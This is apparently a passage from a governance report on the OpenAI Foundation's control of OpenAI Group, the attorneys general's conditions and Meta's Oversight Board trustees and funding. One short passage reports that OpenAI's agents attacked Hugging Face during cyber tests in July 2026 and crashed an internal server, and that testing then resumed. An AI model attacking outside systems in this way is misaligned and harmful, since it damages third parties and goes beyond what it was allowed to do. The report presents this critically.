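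The Foundation's finances may also discourage caution. Besides its shares, it has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which becomes valuable if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed, although the committee's members would not receive the money personally.

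## Who can change the rules that give the OpenAI Foundation control?

The OpenAI Foundation's power to choose OpenAI Group's directors comes from its Class N stock, and the company cannot weaken that stock's rights without the Foundation's written approval. But the Foundation's directors can give up this power. In December 2024, when the nonprofit's board still had full control of the business, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got the plan changed, and they would have a say in any new attempt to end the nonprofit's control.

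### Six things the company cannot do alone

The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes the Foundation's consent rights from the company's certificate. As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

1. change the company's corporate governance guidelines;
2. change Article III of the certificate, which contains the company's mission;
3. sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which usually means a merger or sale that passes control to someone else;
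4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue any other stock that can vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
6. change the certificate or bylaws in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of the Class N holder.

Not For Private Gain cites Article III for the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The company therefore apparently needs approval to drop that rule, as it does to change the mission statement.

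The limits on new stock prevent the company from weakening the Foundation's control while leaving the rules unchanged. Without those limits, the company could issue a large block of Class N stock to an investor, who could then outvote the Foundation within the class.

The company can authorize more Class B stock, and issue it to pay for acquisitions, without the Foundation's approval. This exception is harder to explain. The company would hardly need it unless Class B stock carried some vote concerning directors, yet only the Foundation can appoint them. The exception may refer to the shareholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If so, a series of large acquisitions could reduce the Foundation's ability to block a removal, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

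The rule on harmful amendments covers only the Foundation's rights as the Class N holder. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, and a change that hurts all ordinary shareholders equally doesn't need its approval under this rule. Some changes would be hard to classify, such as letting a simple majority of shareholders remove directors. The company could argue that the Foundation had kept all its own powers. The Foundation could reply that a right to appoint directors is worth less when others can easily dismiss them.

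### Why the rule mentions mergers

The rule on harmful amendments applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Without those words, a merger could take away rights that a direct amendment could not. Delaware's default rule gives a class of stock a separate vote on amendments that would harm it, but a merger ordinarily needs approval only from the board and a majority of the voting stock.

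Suppose OpenAI Group set up an empty company, Newgroup, with only one class of stock, and then merged into it. Each ordinary share would become a Newgroup share, while the Class N stock would become a small sum of cash. OpenAI Group would cease to exist without anyone having amended its certificate. The Foundation owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, so the other shareholders could have outvoted it and elected Newgroup's directors.

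The approval right over a "Deemed Liquidation Event" might not prevent this, because definitions of that term often exclude mergers that leave the same shareholders in charge. The words about mergers protect the Foundation more clearly, because the company would need the Foundation's approval for a merger in which only the Foundation lost its special rights. "Or otherwise" presumably covers similar moves, such as converting the company into a corporation of another state.

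The Foundation would have some protection even without this clause, since it appoints the board that must propose a merger. The clause matters most if the two boards disagree, because company directors who expected the Foundation to dismiss them might otherwise rush a merger through. It gives no protection when the boards agree, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

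### Could the Foundation's directors give up control?

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. If the 2017 voting rules still apply, as few as four of the eleven directors could approve this.

The Foundation's control is separate from its wealth. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through Class N. The directors could also give up Class N and keep the shares, which would make the Foundation a rich minority shareholder, much as OpenAI proposed in 2024.

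Charity law is the main obstacle to the Foundation's directors giving up its control of OpenAI. The directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. According to Delaware News, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for the Foundation are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Either attorney general could challenge directors who gave the Class N stock away for nothing, because they would have handed a charitable asset to private shareholders.

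A sale at a high price would be harder to challenge. If investors offered the Foundation $50 billion to end its control, its directors could argue that spending the money on health research would do more for humanity than keeping the right to appoint the company's board. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* rejected this kind of reasoning on grounds that would rule out a sale at any price. It argued that control over how OpenAI develops AGI is so important to the charity's purpose that removing it would breach the directors' duty and contradict the nonprofit's certificate.

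Elon Musk's lawsuit against the conversion did not settle the question. As WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* reports, a judge dismissed the case after the jury found that he had sued too late.

At least one current director, Paul Christiano, would probably resist giving up the Foundation's control, though he has only one of eleven votes. When he joined the board in September 2026, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

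The directors could also try to change the mission that limits them, since a majority can ordinarily amend the nonprofit's certificate. The memorandum makes this harder by requiring the Foundation and the company to have identical missions, so the Foundation could not loosen its own without also changing the company's.

OpenAI did not alter these rules when it removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, a change reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate, which a tax form cannot amend. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he did not consider the deletion very consequential, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security.

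### How the plan to end nonprofit control changed

According to Business Standard, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' profits. Under the December plan, a public benefit corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

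By then both attorneys general were already investigating. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review on 9 October 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to convert, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California had apparently started earlier, since the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation that had lasted a year and a half by October 2025. Lawfare noted, while the plans were still changing, that whether OpenAI could proceed depended on how these two officials interpreted the nonprofit's articles of incorporation.

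On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office credits her and Bonta with prompting the change. Public pressure may also have helped, since a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April. Ten days after the announcement, however, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

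The May announcement did not define control. In a letter to the attorneys general that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that ordinary shareholder control would give the nonprofit too little power, because the company's directors would still have to balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit, their successors would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The letter asked for a certificate that put the mission first and gave the nonprofit explicit power to dismiss directors and executives.

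The attorneys general obtained part of this. The final certificate puts the mission first on safety and security, but not on other matters. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, while dismissing executives remains the job of the company's board. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan:

| | Structure before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
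|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors, can remove them and can veto safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once OpenAI develops it | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

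Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the result as largely consistent with the status quo, since the nonprofit still technically controlled the business. Not For Private Gain called it a significant downgrade from the old structure but a substantial improvement on the December plan. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's right to appoint the board, but the nonprofit lost its power to manage the business and its claim to the largest profits.

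OpenAI's directors already had a duty to the mission when OpenAI proposed ending nonprofit control. OpenAI dropped the proposal only after two officials with the power to enforce that duty intervened.

### The attorneys general's conditions

California set out its conditions in the memorandum, which OpenAI signed, and Delaware repeated nearly all of them in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain counts 20. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published its assessment of OpenAI's record on each:

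| Assessment | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Both headquarters stay in California. The Foundation controls the company through Class N. The company has the Foundation's mission. The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its principles. The safety committee can halt releases. |
| Presumed compliant | The Foundation's directors serve the mission and the public. The Foundation holds its charitable assets in California. The company gets approval for the six acts listed above. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual right of approval. Its chair stays off the company's board. Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly. The Foundation gives notice of major changes. Directors on both boards take yearly training. |
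| Partially compliant | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others. |
| Potentially noncompliant | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security. The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs. Most company directors are independent. |
| Uncertain | The company has conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of independent directors. |
| Too early to judge | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board. The company publishes a yearly report on its mission. |

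These assessments come from critics of the restructuring, but they found no clear breach of any condition. The critics presumed compliance with eight conditions because they had no public evidence either way, and OpenAI had not yet published its first yearly report, due around late October 2026. OpenAI appointed Christiano after these assessments, which meets Delaware's condition on a second director and arguably California's.

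The most serious doubt is about the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. Not For Private Gain cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired the server and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

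This is evidence of poor safety decisions, but weaker evidence that the company broke the condition. The condition limits what directors may consider, and directors who thought only about the mission could still misjudge a risk or never hear about it. Proving a breach would probably require board papers or testimony showing that directors weighed the cost of a delay against safety.

Other investigations may produce evidence about the conditions. A coalition of attorneys general is examining user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). That inquiry is separate from the restructuring, but its findings could be relevant to the condition about teenagers. California has also confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it is investigating OpenAI.

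### What notice must OpenAI give?

The memorandum requires the Foundation to give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment to the company's certificate that would remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce its other Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

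The notice must contain all the facts that matter to the review, and California can treat an incomplete notice as never filed. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's conditions set the same notice period, except for a move of headquarters, and give the state a broader right to notice of governance changes.

California's 21-day rule covers amendments to the certificate but not to the bylaws, which set the majority needed to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The rule also does not explicitly mention a decision to surrender the Class N stock. Such a decision would probably be covered as a change of control, since the Foundation's control depends on that stock, but the memorandum does not define the term.

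If the Foundation notified California that it planned to give up its right to appoint directors, the attorney general would have three weeks to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit, but the right to notice would not itself include a veto. The two sides might disagree about whether notice was enough. OpenAI could argue that a rule requiring notice of such amendments implies that the Foundation may agree to them. The attorney general could argue that notice does not release the Foundation from the separate promise that it will keep the sole power to appoint directors for as long as it holds Class N.

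### How long do the conditions last?

The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties consent in writing, but its promises about control depend on the Foundation holding Class N stock. If the Foundation gave up the stock, it would lose its right to appoint directors and its consent rights without any change to the memorandum. The requirement for a safety committee at the Foundation and the company's mission would remain, but the Foundation could no longer replace directors who neglected the mission.

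The memorandum has no special procedure for amendments. The parties would presumably change it the way they made it, by a written agreement between the attorney general's office and OpenAI. Its terms don't require a court's approval, a public hearing or advance publication of the change. OpenAI would also need Delaware's agreement to relax the conditions that the two states share, because Delaware could still insist on its own version if only California relaxed them.

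Both attorneys general are elected, so the conditions depend partly on the views of whoever holds those offices. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy, and an attorney general who feared losing those jobs might accept weaker conditions on control. OpenAI did promise to keep both headquarters in the state, which Bonta counted among the concessions he had won, but that promise is subject to its directors' legal duties and to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission.

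### What would a stock market listing change?

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers to list its shares. It had not decided when to list, and told reporters that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the company might list in 2027.

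A stock market listing would not by itself end the Class N rights. OpenAI Group could sell public investors shares that carry no vote for directors, and the Foundation would still appoint the whole board. The company would need the Foundation's approval to let public shareholders elect even one director. It would also need approval to rewrite its certificate in a way that weakened Class N, and companies commonly rewrite their certificates before they list.

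Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a listing and to publish any approval the Foundation gives. It asks for the same assurance about the safety committee's right to approve company decisions, because that right comes from a private contract. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send California any material amendment to this contract promptly, so California might see an amendment only after the parties have signed it. But California is entitled to advance notice of any amendment that would materially change the committee's authority.

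Bracy's coalition wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that protects investors, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. She argues that many investors will be surprised to learn that a charity controls the company. Fuller disclosure would also help the public check the Foundation's powers. But investors who understood that the Foundation may put its mission ahead of their returns might offer less for the shares. That would give OpenAI a reason to seek weaker Foundation rights, which the coalition would not want.

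Fried expects this kind of pressure. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he told Gioino, "it wouldn't surprise me if OpenAI goes back to the attorneys general" to have the 2025 agreement modified. He added that Altman seems effective at getting what he wants.

The 2024 funding round supports the forecast, since OpenAI accepted investors' terms that gave it a strong reason to change its structure. Later events make the forecast less certain. The Foundation's control had not kept private investors away, since they put in new money in March 2026, five months after OpenAI agreed to the conditions, and the company reached a valuation of $852 billion. An attorney general who loosened the safety conditions after the Hugging Face attack would also have to explain why.

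OpenAI could make a more limited request for an override like Anthropic's, which would let a large majority of shareholders end the Foundation's control. It could cite Fried and Reiter, who extend their warning about overseers who do too much to OpenAI, though they do not claim to know whether society would be better off without such protected overseers. Shareholders currently have no way to replace the Foundation as overseer.

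If OpenAI wrote this override into the company's certificate, the Foundation would have to approve the amendment and notify both attorneys general. The company's board and shareholders would also have to vote for it. OpenAI would also want both states to agree in writing, to avoid a dispute over the promise that the Foundation will keep control. Public shareholders would have little reason to block the amendment, even if they had enough votes, because it would increase their power.

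## Who chooses the members and trustees of Meta's Oversight Board?

Meta appoints the Oversight Board's trustees, who appoint and remove the Board's members. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a member itself, but it can replace the trustees, who can. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

### The three layers

The Board decides cases and, under its charter (2023), has between 11 and 40 members. A panel of five handles a standard case under the bylaws. Oversight Board LLC, a Delaware limited liability company, contracts with the members, pays them and employs the staff. The Oversight Board Trust, a purpose trust like Anthropic's, owns that company and holds the money that Meta provides.

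Up to six individual trustees make the trust's main decisions. A corporate trustee, which must be a bank or trust company, keeps the accounts and invests the funds.

The trust agreement of the Oversight Board (2025), last amended on 22 December 2025, automatically makes each individual trustee a manager of the company, a post the trustee loses on leaving the trust. The Board's co-chairs are also managers, but only the trustees, acting as managers, appoint and remove Board members.

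| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | The Board, subject to the trustees' approval | The trustees, for breaking the code of conduct |
| Co-chair | The co-chairs and the Board, subject to the managers' approval | The managers, or two-thirds of the Board with the managers' approval |
| Executive director | The managers, including the co-chairs | The managers, including the co-chairs |
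| Staff | The executive director | The executive director |
| Individual trustee | Meta | Meta at certain times; the other trustees at any time |
| Chair of the trustees | Meta | Meta, with the consent of most trustees |
| Corporate trustee | Meta | More than 66% of the trustees, with Meta's consent |

The co-chairs have recently gained some influence over the staff. Under the Oversight Board's company agreement (2023), they could interview candidates for director but had no vote. The board's bylaws of June 2025 let them take part, as managers, in appointing and removing the executive director, who picks the staff that sort appeals and prepare the case files.

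### How Meta and the co-chairs chose the first members

Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) said that the company would select a small group of members, who would help select the rest. After that, the Board would lead the selection of members.

Meta began by choosing four co-chairs. Lawfare lists them as Michael McConnell, a former American federal judge; Jamal Greene, a constitutional law professor at Columbia; Catalina Botero Marino, a Colombian lawyer; and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. Meta and the co-chairs then jointly chose candidates for the other seats. Meta announced the first 20 members in May 2020.

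The trustees had to appoint these members formally, but this may have been close to automatic. In December 2019 Meta was still looking for individual trustees, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). The corporate trustee, part of the financial firm Brown Brothers Harriman, also served as the first individual trustee. Under the Oversight Board's company agreement, a corporate trustee filling both roles had to appoint whoever Meta and the co-chairs selected, unless the appointment broke laws on sanctions, money laundering or bribery. Meta also dictated the terms of members' contracts while one trustee held both roles. If Brown Brothers Harriman still did so in May 2020, the co-chairs, whom Meta had picked, were the only check on Meta's choice of the first members.

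### How a new member joins

A committee of Board members now does the recruiting. It has at least three members, and a co-chair leads it. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, an appointment goes through these steps:

1. The committee works out which regions and kinds of expertise the Board will need.
2. It collects names through a public website and interviews candidates, sometimes with the help of a search firm.
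3. The whole Board votes on each person the committee recommends.
4. The trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority.

The bylaws don't limit the trustees' grounds for rejecting a candidate. The trustees can keep people off the Board, but they cannot add anyone the Board has not approved.

The Oversight Board's charter lets Meta propose candidates, as any member of the public can, but gives it no vote on them. Two other documents describe a larger role for Meta. An undated Oversight Board privacy notice told candidates that Facebook and the Board's company would both help screen them and recommend them to the trustees. Under the company agreement, as it stood in August 2023, "the Oversight Board and Facebook" selected later members. That agreement takes precedence over the charter and bylaws if they conflict.

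There may be no real conflict, though. The clause in the company agreement refers to the procedures in the charter and bylaws, which leave selection to the Board. And when the trustees rewrote the company agreement in June 2025, the bylaws described joint recruitment with Meta as done only to form the first Board.

The eligibility rules bar anyone who works for Meta or is suing it from being a member. People employed by groups that campaign on Meta's policies may join, but they must disclose the job and stay out of cases that affect their employer's interests.

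### Who chooses and removes the trustees?

Meta chose the first individual trustees and chooses their successors. Under the Oversight Board's trust agreement, Meta may fill any vacancy when fewer than six trustees are in office, and it must do so if fewer than three remain. The sitting trustees have no vote on the appointment. The main limit is that Meta cannot appoint a current Board member.

Meta also names the trustees' chair, whose vote normally decides a tie. With six trustees in office, the chair and two others can usually outvote the remaining three.

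A trustee first serves for two years and then for terms of three years, without any limit on their number. Each new term starts automatically unless Meta objects. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, "with or without cause", during the last six months of any term, and again for a period after a second or later term begins. The published agreement gives the length of that later period as "sixtwelve (612) months". Someone apparently changed six to twelve and left the old figure in. The difference affects how long a trustee is safe:

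| Term | Meta can demand a resignation, if the period is 12 months | If it is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| First (24 months) | In the last 6 months | In the last 6 months |
| Each later one (36 months) | In the first 12 and the last 6 months | In the first 6 and the last 6 months |

If the correct figure is twelve, Meta can dismiss an experienced trustee without a reason during half of each term. No trustee is protected from such dismissal for more than 18 months in a row, so Meta could replace all six within that time. If the figure is six, replacing them all could take up to two years.

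Meta can act sooner if anyone has filed a complaint with law enforcement in any country accusing a trustee of gross negligence, willful misconduct or certain other wrongs. Nobody has to investigate or prove the complaint first. The clause does not exclude complaints by Meta's own employees, although a false police report would carry risks. Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) already contained this rule.

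The other trustees can remove a trustee at any time and for any reason. When six are in office, four of the other five must agree. Meta then chooses the replacement. The other trustees also decide whether a trustee has become ineligible to serve, but they need Meta's consent to make an exception.

Trustees have a financial reason to want Meta's approval. Each earns $200,000 a year, and the chair earns $220,000, adjusted for inflation since 2019. Anthropic's trustees also lose their posts if they are not re-elected, but their fellow trustees decide.

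The six individual trustees in June 2025 were:

- Kristina Arriaga, who has campaigned for free speech and religious freedom
- Cherine Chalaby
- Stephen Neal, who chaired the trust in July 2022
- Catherine O'Regan
- Robert Post
- Marie Wieck, a director of several companies, including Daimler Truck

The same six trustees signed an amendment to the company agreement in August 2023, so Meta apparently replaced none of them in the intervening 22 months. This is some evidence of restraint by Meta, but the trustees may never have given it cause for complaint.

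Meta can demand a trustee's resignation in ordinary circumstances, although the trust agreement describes the company as having given up its authority over the trust, except for certain "key provisions" and "under exceptional circumstances". Someone needs to be able to replace trustees who neglect their work, which is the problem that Anthropic's shareholder override is meant to solve. But Meta kept this power for itself, even though the Board reviews Meta's decisions, when it could have given the power to the Board's members or required their consent to dismiss a trustee.

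### Can the trustees dismiss a member over a decision?

People Meta consulted in 2019 worried that the company would be able to dismiss board members. In response, the final charter gave that power to the trust, according to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019). The trustees may remove a member mid-term for breaking the code of conduct, but not for "content decisions they have made".

The trustees judge whether a member has broken the code. The Oversight Board's bylaws appear to allow two ways of removing a member. Two-thirds of the other members can vote for removal, subject to the trustees' approval. The trustees can also remove a member without a vote, on their own initiative or at the request of the executive director or a member of the public. One passage in the bylaws could mean that every removal needs the Board's vote, but another expressly lets the managers act alone.

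In either case the managers need the consent of the individual trustees. This adds little protection, because the managers who decide on removals are those same trustees.

The code gives them many possible grounds. Members may not publicly support or criticize politicians in a partisan way, and they must refer journalists' requests to the director. A section headed "Morality" disqualifies a member over any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", which could include an unpopular decision.

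Suppose a member helps to overturn Meta's removal of a post that accuses a president of corruption. The president's supporters complain, and the member defends the decision in a television interview without asking the director first. The trustees could remove the member for the interview but not for the decision, and outsiders would have difficulty telling which was the real reason. The company keeps its handling of such complaints confidential, and the bylaws provide no appeal to anyone outside the trust.

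Several rules make this kind of retaliation harder. The staff assign members to standard cases at random, subject to availability and the need for someone from the region concerned. The Board does not publish the names of the panel, so Meta or an angry government would first have to find out who took part. The charter also forbids the trust from withholding a member's pay because of a decision.

The Oversight Board's charter and bylaws ban dismissing members for their content decisions, but under the Board's trust agreement, trustees are to use those documents only as "guidelines". Trustees who ignored the ban would still have to explain how they were doing their job, because the trust agreement also makes protecting members' independent judgment a "vital role" of the trustees.

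### Can the trustees decline to renew a member?

Members serve three-year terms. The charter and bylaws allow up to three terms, though Lawfare gives the limit as two. Twice a year, the membership committee sends the trustees a list of members who are eligible for another term and want one. Under the bylaws, those who have done what their contracts require "will be automatically approved".

The trustees therefore cannot let a member's term run out just because they dislike the member's decisions. They must find that the member has failed in a duty. Under the 2023 text of the Oversight Board's company agreement, failing in a duty under the member's contract, the charter, the bylaws or the company agreement itself could justify either refusing a new term or ending the contract early. The code of conduct already treats a breach of a member's contract as a breach of the code, so these grounds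 are not as much broader than the code as they sound.

Some duties, such as acting in the interest of the Board, are vague, but attending meetings and keeping to deadlines are easier to check. The staff also report to the trustees every quarter on whether members have done their work and should be paid. A member who finished a full term would normally have twelve of these reports, so trustees who suddenly discovered a failure would have to explain why it wasn't in the earlier ones.

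The charter and bylaws forbid the trustees from removing a member over a content decision, but they do not forbid them from denying a renewal for the same reason. A member denied a new term would have to rely on the promise of automatic approval.

Co-chairs are less protected in that role than as members. The managers can remove a co-chair from the post without the Board's agreement, and the bylaws do not require a breach of the code. A former co-chair stays on the Board but is no longer a manager of the company, and so has no part in choosing the executive director. Former co-chairs also no longer take turns leading the committees that select cases and new members.

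### What could new trustees do to the Board?

If Meta replaced the trustees with people who shared its views, the new trustees could not quickly fill the Board with allies, because a majority of existing members must first vote for each new one. The trustees could reject candidates until the Board chose people they liked. If they kept rejecting candidates, departures could eventually take the Board below the charter's minimum of 11 members.

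Under the nine-year limit, any of the first 20 members still serving must leave by 2029. Trustees appointed by Meta will be able to veto any replacement.

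## Can Meta change the Oversight Board's rules or stop paying for it?

The Oversight Board's members vote on every newcomer, which stops trustees friendly to Meta from quickly packing the Board. But Meta and the trustees can change that rule by amending a document, without a vote of the members. Meta also decides whether to give the trust more money, and it writes the content policies that the Board applies.

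### Who can change each document

Four documents govern the Oversight Board. If two of them conflict, the one higher in this table prevails, according to the Board's June 2025 bylaws.

| Document | Who must agree to a change | Do Board members vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | The individual trustees and Meta | No |
| Company agreement | The individual trustees | No |
| Charter | A majority of the individual trustees, Meta and a majority of the Board | Yes |
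| Bylaws | Depends on the article | On some articles |

The Oversight Board's charter has the strictest rule on amendments, because the trustees, Meta and the Board's members can each block a change. An amendment that adds to the duties of a trustee or a manager of the Board's company also needs that person's approval to take effect.

Meta therefore cannot rewrite the charter alone, for example to delete its promise to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. But nobody can widen the Board's powers without Meta either, because the Board has only the powers in the charter. Even if every member and all six trustees wanted the Board's policy recommendations to bind the company, Meta could refuse without giving a reason. Any of the three parties can block a change to the existing rules, and Meta wrote the original ones.

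### A way around the charter

The trust agreement ranks above the charter but is easier to change. The individual trustees can amend it with Meta's consent if they think this "necessary or advisable" for the trust's purpose (Oversight Board, 2026). An ordinary majority of trustees appears to be enough, or half of them if that half includes the chair.

Meta and the trustees could use this procedure to let the trustees choose Board members directly. The charter would still require a Board committee to select candidates, but the trust agreement would override it. Board members could protest or resign but could not vote the change down.

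The trustees would have to justify such an amendment as serving the trust's purpose, and a trustee who takes seriously the duty to protect members' independent judgment would refuse. But this protection depends on the trustees, whom Meta can eventually replace.

The trustees could also get around the charter by amending the company agreement. They can do this at any time, generally without Meta, but they cannot expand or restrict a manager's role without that manager's consent. All the trustees are managers, so any one of them could resist an amendment that gave the managers new powers over the Board.

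The trustees need Meta's consent to merge, reorganize or liquidate the Oversight Board's company. The August 2023 version of the company agreement also let Meta veto changes to one minor rule, which required the managers to meet Meta at least twice a year to discuss plans and budgets.

### Which bylaws does Meta control?

In September 2019 Facebook said that although it was drafting the bylaws, "ultimately the board alone" would be able to change them. The current bylaws give the Board much less control than that:

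| Part of the bylaws | Who amends it | Who else must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: members, staff and case review | Two-thirds of the Board | The trustees, and Meta for changes to case review |
| Article 2: Meta's commitments | Meta, after consulting the Board and trustees | The trustees, and two-thirds of the Board if it would lose an existing authority |
| Article 3: appeals by users | Meta, after consulting the Board and trustees | The trustees |
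| Article 4: the trust and company | The trustees | Meta and the corporate trustee |
| Article 5: how to amend the bylaws | The trustees, after consulting the Board and Meta | Meta, if it would lose an existing authority |
| Code of conduct | The trustees | Meta, for rules on conflicts of interest, contact with officials and disqualification |

The trustees act here as managers of the company. Nobody may withhold consent unreasonably, and no bylaw may contradict the three higher documents.

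Meta could use Article 3 to make appeals harder. Users now have 15 days after Meta's final decision to take a case to the Board. To cut this to three days, Meta would have to consult the members but would need only the trustees' consent. It could not abolish users' appeals this way, because the charter guarantees them.

Article 5 is a more serious weakness. Under it, the trustees cannot take an authority away from Meta without Meta's consent, but the Board has no equivalent protection. The trustees could therefore delete the rule that two-thirds of the members must agree before Meta removes one of the Board's powers under Article 2. Meta could then amend Article 2 with the trustees' consent. The Board would have a right to be consulted on both changes, but no vote.

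### What have past revisions changed?

At least one revision of the charter has limited Meta's power over the Board. The original charter, which Facebook published in September 2019, required the Board to accept any urgent case the company referred to it. By February 2023 the charter let the co-chairs refuse. The Board must decide an urgent case within 30 days, so being able to send as many as it liked would have given the company some control over the Board's time.

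Other changes gave more power to Meta and the trustees together. In October 2020, according to Facebook, the company could remove the trustees' chair from that role only for breaking the rules of the position, and only with the corporate trustee's consent. Meta can now do so for any reason if most of the trustees agree. The corporate trustee could also once veto any amendment to the trust agreement, but it can now veto only amendments that add to its own duties.

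The Oversight Board's bylaws also now rank its governing documents more clearly, to the Board's disadvantage. The October 2022 version stated only that the charter prevailed over the bylaws. The June 2025 version puts the trust and company agreements above both, so the charter, the only document that a majority of the Board can always protect from changes, now ranks third of four.

### What does "irrevocable" mean?

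Meta describes its grants to the trust as irrevocable, meaning that it cannot take back money it has already given. Meta gave up its interest in that money when it made the transfer, and the trustees can spend it on the Board without asking Meta.

Meta does not have to add money to the trust. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding, which Meta "may or may not follow" in its "sole and absolute discretion". The one exception in the trust agreement is that Meta must pay for the managers' insurance if the trust runs short.

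The bylaws contain a stronger promise, that Meta will fund the trust "upfront for at least six (6) years". If this was a single commitment made when the Board began, it ended around the start of 2026. If it is a continuing commitment, Meta must always keep several years' money in the trust. The continuing version is hard to rely on because the trust agreement, which takes precedence over the bylaws, releases everyone from any duty to contribute more. The promise is also in Article 2, which Meta can amend. A right to money is arguably not an "authority" of the Board, and if it is not, the members could not veto the promise's removal.

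Meta keeps some influence over money it has already given:

- Meta and the trustees must both approve each year's investment plan. If they disagree, the previous plan continues.
- The trustees need Meta's consent to move money to another trust with a similar purpose.
- Meta can take assets out of the trust if it replaces them with others of equal value. The trustees decide whether the values match and can hire an independent appraiser.

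The last power exists to make Meta the owner of the trust's assets for federal income tax purposes. Read literally, it would also let Meta replace the trust's cash with Meta shares. The exchange itself would not make the trust poorer, but the trust's budget would then depend on the share price of the company whose decisions the Board reviews. The corporate trustee would also need Meta's consent to sell the shares.

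If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfill its purpose, they and Meta jointly choose organizations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money. The Board would lose this funding, though Meta would not get it back. Board members have no vote on whether the trust can still fulfill its purpose.

### How long will the money last?

Facebook promised an initial $130 million in December 2019 and expected it to cover about six years. Meta added $150 million in July 2022, bringing the total commitment to $280 million.

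The first commitment implied spending of about $22 million a year. At that rate, $280 million would last almost 13 years, or until late 2032 if spending began in January 2020. At twice that rate, it would have run out in mid-2026. The Board's security therefore depends heavily on its costs, though these figures leave out investment income and any later grants. Meta made the second commitment long before the six years were over. Either the Board was costing more than Facebook had expected, or Meta wanted to keep a large reserve in the trust.

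The corporate trustee sends Meta financial statements every month, so Meta can follow the balance. The corporate trustee may publish the statements once Meta has accepted them, but the trust agreement does not require this.

In 2019 Facebook made the trust responsible for payroll, accounting and reviewing the Board's annual budget. The trust's purpose now also covers other bodies that review content on online platforms, including bodies that governments may require by law. Money spent on those bodies would not be available for the Board's cases.

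The co-chairs, who now help approve the Board's budget, have recently changed. By April 2026, Carozza and San Martín had announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell had finished their terms as co-chairs. Both remained on the Board. Khaled Mansour, a member since 2022, became a co-chair after the members selected him and the trustees appointed him. Meta had picked Thorning-Schmidt and McConnell at the start, so its original choices now have less influence over the budget, but the new co-chairs still cannot make Meta contribute to it.

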